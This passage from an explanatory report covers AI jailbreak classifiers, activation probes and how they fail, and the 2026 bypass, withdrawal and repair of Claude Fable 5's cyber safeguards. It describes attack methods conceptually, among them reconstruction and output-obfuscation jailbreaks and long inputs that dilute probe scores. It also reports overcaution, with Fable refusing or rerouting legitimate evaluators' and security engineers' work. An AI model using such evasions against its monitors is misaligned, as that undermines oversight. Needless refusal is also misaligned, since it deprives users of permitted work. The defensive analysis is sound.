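Anthropic put the classifiers into regular service in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need the classifiers, but could no longer rule this out and wanted experience with them before a later model clearly required them. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons. Their constitution had three categories instead of two, and the middle category covered uses that might be legitimate but could also help an attacker.

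Anthropic warned that the released classifiers might be easier to break than those in the public challenge, because they were smaller and had a lower target for false positives. In Anthropic's new automated tests, a version intended for release blocked 98.3% of a set of successful attacks from the bounty programme, compared with 93.1% for the prototype that had withstood thousands of hours of attack. This is reassuring, but participants had developed those attacks against an early system, and people trying to break the new one would change their approach.

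Anthropic expected the classifiers to fail at times. It predicted that, with quick repairs, a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten.

### Two weaknesses and a classifier that reads both sides

Cunningham and colleagues (2026) describe two general ways, discovered in further testing, to get around classifiers that judge requests and answers separately. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters a harmful request across harmless-looking material and has the model reassemble it. In an output obfuscation attack, the model disguises its answer, sometimes so well that the answer makes sense only to someone who has read the request.

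Disguises of this kind can make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2% of a set of graduate-level science questions when asked normally, but 32.3% under one such attack and 49% under another. The difference between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's capability even less.

Retraining on examples of these attacks would not have fixed the problem, because the answer classifier lacked the information needed to decode the answer. Anthropic therefore replaced the two classifiers with one "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with the request. The request classifier could already do this without special training, but it was larger than the old answer classifier, so running it on every answer increased the safeguards' computation by half.

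### Making the second reading rare

Cunningham and colleagues cut this cost with a two-stage design. If the first stage costs $c_1$ per exchange, the second costs $c_2$, and a share $f$ of traffic reaches the second stage, the average cost is

$$C = c_1 + f\,c_2$$

In the first two-stage version, the screening classifier used about a third as much compute as the second-stage classifier, and about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. With $c_2 = 1$, the average compute is $0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43$. Screening accounts for more than three quarters of that, so reducing the second stage's compute would have saved little.

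The researchers then replaced the screening classifier with a probe, which takes almost no compute to run. With 5.5% of traffic going to the second stage, $C$ falls to about 0.055, roughly an eighth of its earlier value.

Training a probe to judge unfinished answers is awkward because each training label covers a whole exchange. Suppose an answer opens with harmless background and turns harmful halfway through. Ordinary training would push the probe to flag the opening too, and it would then also flag harmless answers that begin the same way. Cunningham and colleagues first average the probe's scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd token does not trigger a refusal. If $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score at position $t$, they then weight the training error at each position by

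$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'}\exp(\bar z_{t'}/\tau)}$$

where $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. They used $\tau = 1$. With one position scored at −3 and another at +3, the first gets 0.25% of the weight and the second 99.75%. The probe can therefore treat the opening as harmless at almost no penalty, but a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange counts heavily.

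The probe also improved accuracy. The mistakes of the probe and the second-stage classifier overlapped less than those of two ordinary classifiers, so combining the probe's score with the second-stage classifier's caught attacks that either would have missed alone. But a probe can fail when the base model changes.

### What the 2026 figures are measured against

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. In the table, a "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that got a system to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

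| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Computing cost (separate classifiers = 100) | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The 40-fold reduction in compute is relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four. Compared with the older pair of classifiers, the reduction is about 29-fold. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system uses roughly 1% of the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

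The refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic and includes correct refusals. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop from the 0.38% measured for the original system in early 2025, but that figure came from 5,000 conversations with another model, under a constitution for chemical weapons. Compared with the 0.073% in the table, the drop is about 32%. Both intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

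The final system had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities per attempt, but the counts are small. The final system and the older pair had 14 vulnerabilities between them. If the two were equally easy to break and every attempt had the same chance of success, the final system would have one or none of the 14 about 15% of the time. The same calculation for the older pair and the exchange classifier gives about 25%.

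The test conditions also differed. The systems protected different Claude models, and for both two-stage systems Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top prize to $35,000 and gave participants practice questions with the grading criteria. Reading both sides of a conversation very plausibly helps, because it supplies information that the old answer classifier lacked, but the table alone is modest evidence of how much it helps.

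### Why old attacks stop being a good test

A fixed set of attacks loses value partly because developers use it to improve the system. Cunningham and colleagues warn that relying on synthetic tests alone can lead to overfitting, where a classifier improves on the test cases without getting better at stopping other attacks. They reused test data themselves when comparing ways of combining two classifiers, choosing each pair's weights to minimise successful attacks on the same data they used to report the results. This probably had little effect, since equal weights did almost as well for the probe and the classifier it worked best with. As a precaution, they included only attacks from people whose work had never entered the training data.

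A more capable base model can also make discarded attacks dangerous. Anthropic removes jailbreaks from its automated tests if they are so complicated that even a model without safeguards cannot answer properly. This is sensible for the current model, but a later one may be able to follow the same instructions, and a test set carried over from its predecessor would not contain them. Developers should therefore repeat the filtering on the original set of attacks for each new model.

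Old attacks are still useful for finding regressions. Sharma and colleagues recommend tests for each type of jailbreak, because a new classifier can improve on average but become much worse against one type. Passing those tests shows only that old weaknesses have not returned.

### When to renew a red-team

A new round of red-teaming makes most sense after a change that could invalidate the last one, such as a new classifier, a new base model or a different product. Testing the complete service each time can catch bugs such as the 128-token leak, which a test of the classifier alone would have missed. Outside research can also make earlier results obsolete. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, describes a more powerful attack method that the UK AI Security Institute developed in February 2026, a month after Anthropic published its results. Hours of red-teaming without such a method are weak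 evidence of how well the system would resist it.

Anthropic also commits to reviewing its safeguards at least once a year. If it learns of a change that seriously weakens its case for them, it promises to investigate and act within 30 days. It monitors, among other things, the number of active bounty hunters and the price of jailbreaks on black markets. If a buyer pays more than the bounty, people have less reason to report what they find. A lack of reports may mean that the system is strong, or that participants have given up or sold their discoveries elsewhere.

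Developers also need to renew their test questions. In the 2024 bounty programme, more than 30 reports answered the easiest question and only four answered the hardest. A system can therefore look stronger or weaker depending on which questions its developer chooses. Sharma and colleagues advise choosing questions that an attacker would need answered.

### What "no universal jailbreak found" means

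Participants spent about 1,736 hours attacking the final system of January 2026, and none found a technique that got it to answer all eight questions with half the detail of an unguarded model. This is good evidence that such a technique is hard to find for people with similar skills and tools. But people spent more than twice as long on the 2025 challenge, which produced one universal jailbreak. At that rate, there would be about a 63% chance of finding none in 1,736 hours. Estimating real risk from these hours would also require assumptions about who the attackers are.

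The two-stage system without the probe shows how much test results depend on who the attackers are. Bounty participants made 569,000 attempts without finding one jailbreak that got detailed answers to every question. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for this system, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

The definition of "universal" also leaves out serious failures, such as the final system's one high-risk vulnerability, which let attackers get answers to at least six of the eight questions. When Anthropic published the first results in 2025, the programmer Simon Willison objected to the focus on universal jailbreaks, arguing that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps.

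Anthropic focuses on universal jailbreaks because it expects an amateur weapon-maker to need help with many steps over weeks or months. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model. An amateur with an unguarded AI model completes each step with probability 0.95. With the classifiers in place, the attacker gets full detail 60% of the time and partial detail, which halves the chance of success to about 0.5, the other 40%:

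$$0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.77$$

For a project of 50 independent steps, the chance of finishing falls from $0.95^{50}$, about 8%, to $0.77^{50}$, about 2 in a million. For a project of five steps, it falls only from 77% to 27%. The model is crude because real attackers can retry a failed step and some steps are much harder than others. Still, it shows why partial protection could be very effective against a long weapons project and much less effective against a short task.

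As of June 2026, Anthropic still maintained that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for its model Claude Mythos. The company described the jailbreak that prompted the US government to intervene as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" (Willison, 2026).

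## Filters built on a model's internals when the model or its inputs change

The probe in Anthropic's two-stage system reads the activations of one version of Claude, so updating Claude can make the probe less accurate. A probe can also fail if the model stays the same but users start sending inputs unlike those the probe was trained on.

### From activations to a verdict

Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, its activations, for every token it reads. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes that take 3,584 to 5,120 of these numbers from one layer, averaged over the last eight tokens of the prompt. A linear probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds up the results and adds an offset:

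$$s(x) = w \cdot x + b = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$$

The filter flags the prompt if $s(x)$ reaches a cutoff. Suppose a probe reads only three activations, with weights 2, −1 and 0.5, an offset of −1 and a cutoff of 1.5. A prompt with activations 1.5, 0.4 and 0.8 scores 2.0, so the filter flags it. After a model update, the same prompt might produce activations of 1.2, 0.6 and 0.8. It would then score 1.2 and pass, even though the probe had not changed.

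Some changes to the activations do not change the score. If the first number rises by 1 and the second by 2, the effects cancel out. An update therefore harms a linear probe only if it moves the activations along the direction of its weights. The same is true of a linear filter on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a whole text.

### A simulated update

In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested how much change such a filter can tolerate. They computed embeddings of 10,000 online comments with two small Qwen models and trained a linear filter to recognise toxic ones. They did not update the models. Instead, they left the filter unchanged and added random noise to each test embedding $z$, then rescaled it to length 1:

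$$z' = \frac{z + \varepsilon}{\lVert z + \varepsilon \rVert}, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

The filter's accuracy was measured by AUC, the chance that it scores a random toxic comment higher than a random harmless one. The AUC started at 85% to 90% and dropped by less than 5% with $\sigma$ below 0.01, but fell to 49.75% at $\sigma = 0.028$, about the same as guessing (50%).

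The filter's confidence fell much less, from an average of 85% to 73%, and 72% of its wrong verdicts had a confidence above 80%. Random noise can push a score far to the wrong side of the cutoff, and the filter assigns high confidence to scores far from the cutoff. An operator who monitored only average confidence could miss the failure.

The simulated change was much larger than Sahoo and colleagues suggest. They describe $\sigma = 0.02$ as a rotation of about 1°, but their formula rotates the embedding by about 31°. It adds noise of size $\sigma$ to each of the embedding's 896 numbers, so the noise has a total length of about $0.02\sqrt{896} \approx 0.6$, compared with 1 for the embedding.

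The noise also differs from a real update because each comment gets its own random shift. A real update changes one set of model weights, so similar texts are likely to move together and may keep their order. Sahoo and colleagues report that accuracy also collapsed when they moved every embedding by the same small vector. That result is hard to explain, since a shared shift should change all the scores by nearly the same amount. They acknowledge that their method may not resemble real updates and that they don't know the size of real drift.

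### What real updates change

Tsatsos trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a chat model and a reasoning model trained on text from a stronger model. The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. In the reasoning models, the activations of individual prompts rotated by roughly 16° to 38°, about as far as in the simulation, so real updates of this size evidently do not necessarily make a probe useless.

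Other updates do more damage. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested probes on two models after quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, and after fine-tuning. The AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 1% to 3% of quantization tests and in 43% to 54% of fine-tuning tests. Drops this large were also more common for some tasks than others, affecting 57% of tests with probes for private information, 36% with probes for harmful requests and 8% with probes trained on XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts with similar wording. Tsatsos also trained on XSTest, which may partly explain why Tsatsos's results were better.

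A filter can fail seriously while its AUC stays stable, because AUC measures only the order of the scores and doesn't depend on the cutoff. Suppose scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, with a mean of 0 for harmless prompts and 3 for harmful ones. The operator sets the cutoff at 2.33 to flag 1% of harmless prompts. If an update then moves every score by the same amount, the AUC stays the same, but the old cutoff flags a different share of prompts.

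| Change in every score | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts caught | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 75% | 98% |
| Up by 1 | 9% | 95% | 98% |
| Down by 1 | 0.04% | 37% | 98% |

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) found both kinds of failure in real models. When Mistral turned a base model into a chat model, a fixed probe's false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while its AUC fell by only 0.0058. Between two versions of Mistral's chat model, detection fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, and again the AUC hardly changed. Across 18 tests on 16 updates, the false positive rate at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in one. Four later steps in the training of existing chat models changed the false positive rate by at most 22%, so small updates may be safer. However, Shire and Kim also changed the data and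 prompt format between the two halves of their study, which makes types of update hard to compare.

The simplest repair is to choose a new cutoff using the updated model's scores on stored harmless prompts. With 1,000 such prompts, this brought the false positive rate back to within about 2% of its target on average in all nine cases that Shire and Kim examined. The repair does not guarantee the old detection rate. In the case with the largest rise in false positives, detection was 39.6% before the update and 35.1% after the repair. The stored prompts also have to be free of harmful ones, because adding ten high-scoring harmful prompts to the 1,000 raised the new cutoff so far that the filter caught less than 2% of harmful prompts.

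A company can also repair the probe. Duan found that retraining on the new activations recovered most of the lost AUC. Mapping the new activations back onto the old ones, which requires no labels, repaired all 111 damaged probes as measured by AUC. But when Shire and Kim used one version of this mapping and kept the old cutoff, the false positive rate was still too high or too low by a factor of more than 1.5 in every case. A repaired probe therefore still needs to be tested at its cutoff, even if its AUC has recovered.

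Retraining the probe is especially important if the company used its score to train the new model. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) warns that a fixed probe's score can then fall while the unwanted behaviour continues.

### When inputs grow from short to very long

Google DeepMind studied a different change, in input length, while preparing probes to detect when users ask its Gemini models for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained most of their probes on short inputs and tested them on very long ones. To make the long attacks, they placed harmful requests before, after or between large collections of code. Their long harmless inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

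The basic linear probe averages the scores of all tokens, so a long input dilutes a short harmful request. Suppose 50 harmful tokens score +5 each and all others score −1. In a prompt of 100 tokens the average is +2, but in one of 900,000 tokens it is about −1. With a cutoff of 0, the filter would catch the short prompt and miss the long one.

An attention probe gives more weight to the tokens that seem important, but the weights still have to add up to 1 across the whole input. Hundreds of thousands of unimportant tokens can together outweigh a few important ones. Kramár and colleagues therefore redesigned the probe to calculate a weighted average within every stretch of ten tokens and use the highest result:

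$$\bar v_t = \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j}, \qquad \text{score} = \max_t \bar v_t$$

Here $v_j$ is the score of token $j$ and $\alpha_j$ is its weight. In the example, a stretch made up only of harmful tokens scores +5 no matter how long the input is.

Taking a probe's maximum score can cause more false alarms on longer inputs, because they contain more tokens that could score high by accident. One design, which used the highest-scoring token in each of 20 separate calculations, caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of long harmless inputs.

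| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Highest ten-token average | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Highest single tokens, 20 calculations | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |

The attention probe missed only slightly more short attacks than the redesigned one, so a test on short inputs would not have revealed its main weakness. Training on long inputs also fixed the problem but was 22 times as expensive. The redesign worked almost as well without the added expense.

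The redesigned probe still missed many attacks when inputs changed in other ways: 26% of those spread over several messages and 42% of those that another AI model had disguised as stories. The long inputs were artificial, and many of the study's results have wide margins of error. But the failures of the first two probes are far too large to be due to chance, and a company could check for such failures whenever it raises its limit on input length.

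### Testing a filter after a model update

A company can catch many of these problems before release if it keeps a set of attacks and harmless requests, together with the filter's score and verdict on each. After an update, it could test the filter in five steps:

1. Run all the stored requests through the new model with the old probe and cutoff.
2. Compare each verdict with the one before the update, separately for each type of attack and length of input.
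3. Choose a new cutoff using some of the harmless requests and check it on the rest. If the filter still misses too many attacks, refit the probe on the new model's activations and repeat the comparison.
4. Run the new model and filter on a copy of live traffic while the old system continues to serve users, and have people review the requests on which the two filters disagree.
5. Switch to the new system once it passes, and keep the old one ready in case of problems.

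The first step takes little effort. Shire and Kim counted how many stored harmless prompts the filter flagged before and after an update. Comparing the two counts detected 94% of the cases in which the false positive rate had at least doubled or halved, and gave false alarms in 11% of the other cases. A check based on the AUC detected 2% of the cases with such a change.

The harmless requests should come from real traffic, because thresholds set on curated prompts can produce several times the intended number of false positives. The company also needs many of them, because at a false positive rate of 0.05%, 1,000 requests would usually produce no flags or one, too few to reveal a doubling of the rate. With 100,000 requests, a doubling would raise the expected number of flags from 50 to 100.

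The second step follows Sharma and colleagues' advice to test each type of attack separately. For one type, Tehabsim and colleagues found that a detector had an AUC of 0.918 on Llama-3 but caught only 0.2% of the attacks at a cutoff meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts. If the filter also reads answers, the company has to generate new ones with the updated model, since stored answers do not show how that model would respond.

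In the third step, a more capable model may justify a stricter cutoff than its predecessor's, to widen the safety margin. The live trial in the fourth step mainly tests for false positives. In the running example, 100,000 requests would include only about one that is harmful, so the company still needs stored and newly written attacks to measure misses.

### Counting newly missed attacks

Suppose the old and new filters each catch 980 of 1,000 stored attacks. The totals suggest that nothing has changed, but an item-by-item comparison could look like this:

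| | New filter catches | New filter misses |
|---|---|---|
| Old filter caught | 965 | 15 |
| Old filter missed | 15 | 5 |

The 15 attacks that the old filter caught and the new one misses are negative flips. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as

$$\text{NFR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left(\hat y_i^{\,\text{new}} \ne y_i,\ \hat y_i^{\,\text{old}} = y_i\right)$$

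where $y_i$ is the correct label and $\hat y_i$ is a filter's verdict. Here the rate is 15/1,000, or 1.5%. The rate can never exceed the new filter's total error rate, so an accurate filter always has a low one. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) therefore divides it by that error rate. The result is 1.5%/2%, which means that 75% of the new filter's misses are attacks the old filter caught.

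The newly missed attacks matter most if they have something in common. If all 15 use the same jailbreak technique and the set contains 20 examples of it, the new filter misses at least three quarters of those examples. Attackers may already know the technique and try it again after the update, and catching 15 other attacks that the old filter missed doesn't prevent this.

Some flips happen by chance whenever a company retrains a model. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found differences even between models trained in the same way, though changing the safety training data made a larger difference than repeating the training. A company could train the same filter twice and count the flips between the two copies to estimate how many to expect from chance. It should still look at what flipped, because a dangerous attack that now succeeds is a problem whatever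 the cause.

Testing with stored attacks can also miss that a filter has become easier to fool. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) extends the idea of negative flips to robustness, meaning cases where the old model withstood altered versions of an input and the new one does not. To find these cases, a tester has to attack both models again with altered inputs.

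The same comparison works for harmless requests. In the running example, the old and new filters might each wrongly block 5,000 requests a day. If only half of these were the same requests, the new filter would block 2,500 requests a day that the old one let through, although the total had not changed.

### Safety regressions in released models

The base model's own refusals can also get worse in an update. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant* (2026) compares the model with its predecessor on difficult conversations based on real use, where higher scores are better.

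| Content | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant |
|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behaviour | 96.5% | 92.6% |
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 83.2% | 92.1% |
| Self-harm | 92.3% | 89.5% |
| Sexual content | 92.6% | 86.6% |
| Graphic violence | 85.2% | 78.1% |

With the three other categories included, the simple average fell only from 91.6% to 90.5%. The large gain on nonviolent illicit behaviour offset a little under half of the losses elsewhere. OpenAI took the comparison scores from the latest versions of the older models rather than from earlier reports, which makes the comparison fairer.

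*Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Raises Safety Concerns in AI Testing* reports similar results from Google, whose Gemini 2.5 Flash did 4.1% worse than Gemini 2.0 Flash on a text safety test and 9.6% worse on one with images. By contrast, Google's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* reports that this later model is safer overall than Gemini 3 Flash.

Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, gave the same 726 adversarial prompts to successive models and had people rate the answers. With text prompts, the share that produced a harmful answer was 4.3% for GPT-4o and 26.2% for GPT-5. For Claude, it rose from under 3% with Sonnet 3.5 to about 20% with Sonnet 4.5. The paper's summary also reports that GPT's rate for text prompts fell by 4%, which appears to conflict with the GPT figures above. Both sets of figures show an overall increase for GPT and Claude, but its size is uncertain.

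*JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that newer models were usually harder to break. It also found that some small models resisted complicated jailbreaks only because they could not follow the instructions, which is a reason to retest attacks that failed on an earlier model when a more capable one replaces it.

*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) used an automated search to develop new attacks against each generation of Google's Gemma models. The success rate was 19.0% for Gemma 2, 33.7% for Gemma 3 and 12.3% for Gemma 4, based on only three runs per model. Of the attacks that succeeded on one generation, only 1.4% to 7.9% worked on another. A developer who tested Gemma 3 only with attacks that had worked on Gemma 2 would have seen few failures and could have concluded that the new model was safer.

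## Claude Fable 5's cyber safeguards: bypass, withdrawal and repair

In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government restricted access to it because Amazon researchers had found a way to bypass some of its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic withdrew the model, trained a new classifier and brought Fable back on 1 July. In September it changed its rules to permit much of the work that the new classifier had made harder.

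### From launch to return

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June together with Claude Mythos 5. They share the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic released it only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of companies that use Anthropic's strongest models to defend important software. In the month before the launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on cyber safeguards.

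The tests before launch had gone well. Anthropic reported that participants in a bug bounty had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Fable complied with none of an outside tester's single-message requests for help with cyberattacks, including some that used 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test but had not completed one.

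On 12 June the government placed both models under export controls, which barred foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. These organisations operate and defend critical infrastructure, according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

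Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the government acted after learning of the Amazon report. The researchers had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic does not say what damage the government feared or how it judged the risk. CyberScoop reporter Johnson writes that Anthropic and the Commerce Department both described an agreement to release the models with new guardrails and classifiers against jailbreaks. The bypass itself therefore seems to have been the government's main concern.

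The agreement covered more than the classifier. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* mentions an offer of expanded early access for the government. Anthropic promised to let officials test its most capable models and their safeguards before release, and to tell them about significant jailbreaks. Because the government also got these promises, its decision to lift the controls is only weak evidence that it thought the new classifier was enough.

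### Four categories of cyber use

After Fable's return, Anthropic published a list of what the cyber classifiers should block and allow.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, malware, hiding an attack from security software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised attacks that test a system's defences), writing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to known legitimate users |
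| Low-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can find, scanning public systems, testing encryption protocols | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

The first category includes some techniques that defenders use regularly, such as evading security software to test it. Anthropic prohibits them because they help attackers much more than defenders and often appear in real attacks.

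Some of these distinctions would be hard for a classifier to apply even if it interpreted every request correctly. A penetration tester and a criminal can send the same request, and the difference is whether the target's owner has agreed. The two kinds of vulnerability finding are even harder to tell apart, because nobody knows how difficult a vulnerability is to find until someone has found it. The line between them also moves whenever a competitor releases a better model. A search that counts as high-risk in July could count as low-risk by December even if nobody rewrites the rules, which is a form of concept shift.

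### Why Anthropic set a wide safety margin

Anthropic made the safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that it blocks on purpose, much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A simple calculation shows why a company might do this. Let $p$ be the chance that a request is harmful, $D$ the damage if the system lets a harmful request through, and $B$ the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking does less expected damage than allowing when $pD > (1-p)B$, or

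$$p > \frac{B}{B + D}$$

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a wrongful block, the operator should block every request with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. If a more capable model makes a miss 999 times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.1%. The fallback to Claude Opus 4.8 also lowers the threshold, because the user still gets an answer, which makes $B$ smaller.

The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. Suppose a jailbreak lowers a harmful request's classifier score from 0.9 to 0.6. The classifier would miss the request if it blocked at 0.7, but would still catch it if it blocked at 0.5.

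The Hacker News (2026) points out that the launch figure for fallbacks, under 5% of sessions, sets an upper limit on the disruption to harmless work. But that figure is an average over all sessions, and the rate for a particular group of users could be much higher. If security engineers account for 2% of sessions and trigger the safeguards in every one, they add only two percentage points to the average.

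Before the withdrawal, several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. On ProgramBench, a programming benchmark, the rate of fallback to Opus 4.8 was 100%.

### How serious the bypass was

Anthropic distinguishes universal jailbreaks from two less serious kinds. A minor jailbreak gets the model to do something inside the safety margin, which is unlikely to be harmful. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour. Anthropic classified the Amazon technique, and every other jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June, as minor.

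Its main evidence was a comparison with weaker models. Models including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic listed, including the small and inexpensive Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one exploit demonstration. An attacker who wanted those results would have gained nothing by bypassing Fable's safeguards.

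This comparison is the right one for judging the uplift from what the Amazon researchers obtained, but it is weaker evidence about what else their technique could have obtained. A bypass that works for vulnerabilities Haiku can exploit might also work for ones that only Fable can find, and checking this requires trying it on harder targets. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos-class models, but it did not describe any tests on harder vulnerabilities when it announced the repair.

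The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, tested the safeguards before and after the repair. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong", but this is Anthropic's summary, not a published assessment with results. Because the praise also covers the version that the government had restricted, it does not show how much the repair improved the safeguards. CAISI may have considered the old safeguards strong overall while other officials considered any bypass unacceptable.

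Security professionals objected to the ban while it was in force. According to The Executive Brief's *Trump export control order forced Anthropic to disband Mythos derivative Fable 5*, a podcast summary, Katie Moussouris, who helped create Microsoft's first bug bounties, was among the signatories of a letter. They argued that the ban would do little to stop attackers and would deprive defenders of a tool for finding and fixing flaws. Anthropic's comparison supports the first point for the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report. It does not show whether attackers could easily replace Fable's stronger abilities, which its safeguards were supposed to keep from them anyway.

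Several other testers have reported partial successes against Fable's cyber safeguards. Almost all the public evidence comes through Anthropic, which hired some of the testers and reviewed their results.

| Tester and model | Result | Status of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon researchers, Fable 5 | Several vulnerabilities and one exploit demonstration | Anthropic confirmed the bypass and classed it as minor |
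| UK AI Security Institute, Fable 5 | Progress towards a universal jailbreak | Incomplete, from a brief test before launch |
| Trajectory Labs, Fable 5.1 | 11 candidate breaks in about 74 hours, four of which led to a working exploit | Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and found that a weaker model had supplied the critical steps in all four |
| Gray Swan, Fable 5.1 | Useful answers to 2 of 100 dual-use questions and none of 100 harmful ones | An automated attack, without working exploits |
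| 10a Labs, Fable 5.1 | Nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon, from more than 6,700 prompts | The tester's own conclusion, quoted by Anthropic |

The Trajectory Labs result is the hardest to interpret. Anthropic expects that less capable models could have produced comparable results without Fable's help, but it reports no test of this. Running the same tasks with only the weaker model would show how much Fable contributed.

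### What the new classifier fixed

Anthropic worked with the government to train a classifier that recognises the behaviour described in the Amazon report. The classifier now blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, and Anthropic says the answers in the remaining cases are not detailed enough to help an attacker.

A 99% block rate protects less well against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. But real attempts would not be independent, and many blocked requests could lead Anthropic to close the account. It matters more here that what gets through has little value than exactly what percentage is blocked.

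The figure also applies only to the technique that Anthropic trained the classifier to block. Peng and colleagues found that retraining worked much better against repeated attacks than against altered versions of them, and Tehabsim and colleagues found that a repair could weaken a detector against other kinds of attack. To judge the June repair properly, an outsider would need four results:

1. the block rate for the reported technique
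2. the block rate for altered versions that the classifier had not trained on
3. the block rate for unrelated jailbreaks, before and after the repair
4. the false positive rate on ordinary coding, before and after the repair

Anthropic published a number for the first. For the fourth, it acknowledged that the new classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say by how much.

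Even a small increase in wrongful blocks could affect many people. Suppose that 4 million of the 10 million daily requests in the running example concern routine coding, and that a repair wrongly blocks another 0.1% of them. Wrongful blocks would rise from about 5,000 a day to 9,000. The service receives only 100 harmful requests a day and already catches 95, so the repair could prevent at most five more misses a day. It might still be worthwhile if one of those five could cause a disaster, but according to Anthropic, the Amazon technique gave access only to routine defensive work.

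The repair also benefited Anthropic's customers, because the agreement that restored their access required new safeguards. A company in this position may reasonably accept more false positives for a few weeks to make its product available again. But it needs a way to remove them afterwards, or the safeguard will become stricter with every reported bypass.

In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) recalls that many users thought Fable had become less intelligent when it returned in July with stricter safeguards. Within a day, an outside benchmarking company found that the model was the same and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Anthropic had said it would notify users of each fallback, but people who judge a model by its results over several days may still blame the model. An operator should therefore treat a sudden run of complaints about quality as a possible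 sign of false positives.

### Fable 5.1: new permissions and a wide margin

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September under the rule that lets anyone use the model to look for vulnerabilities in source code, but not in compiled programs. Fable 5.1 still blocked exploit writing and penetration testing.

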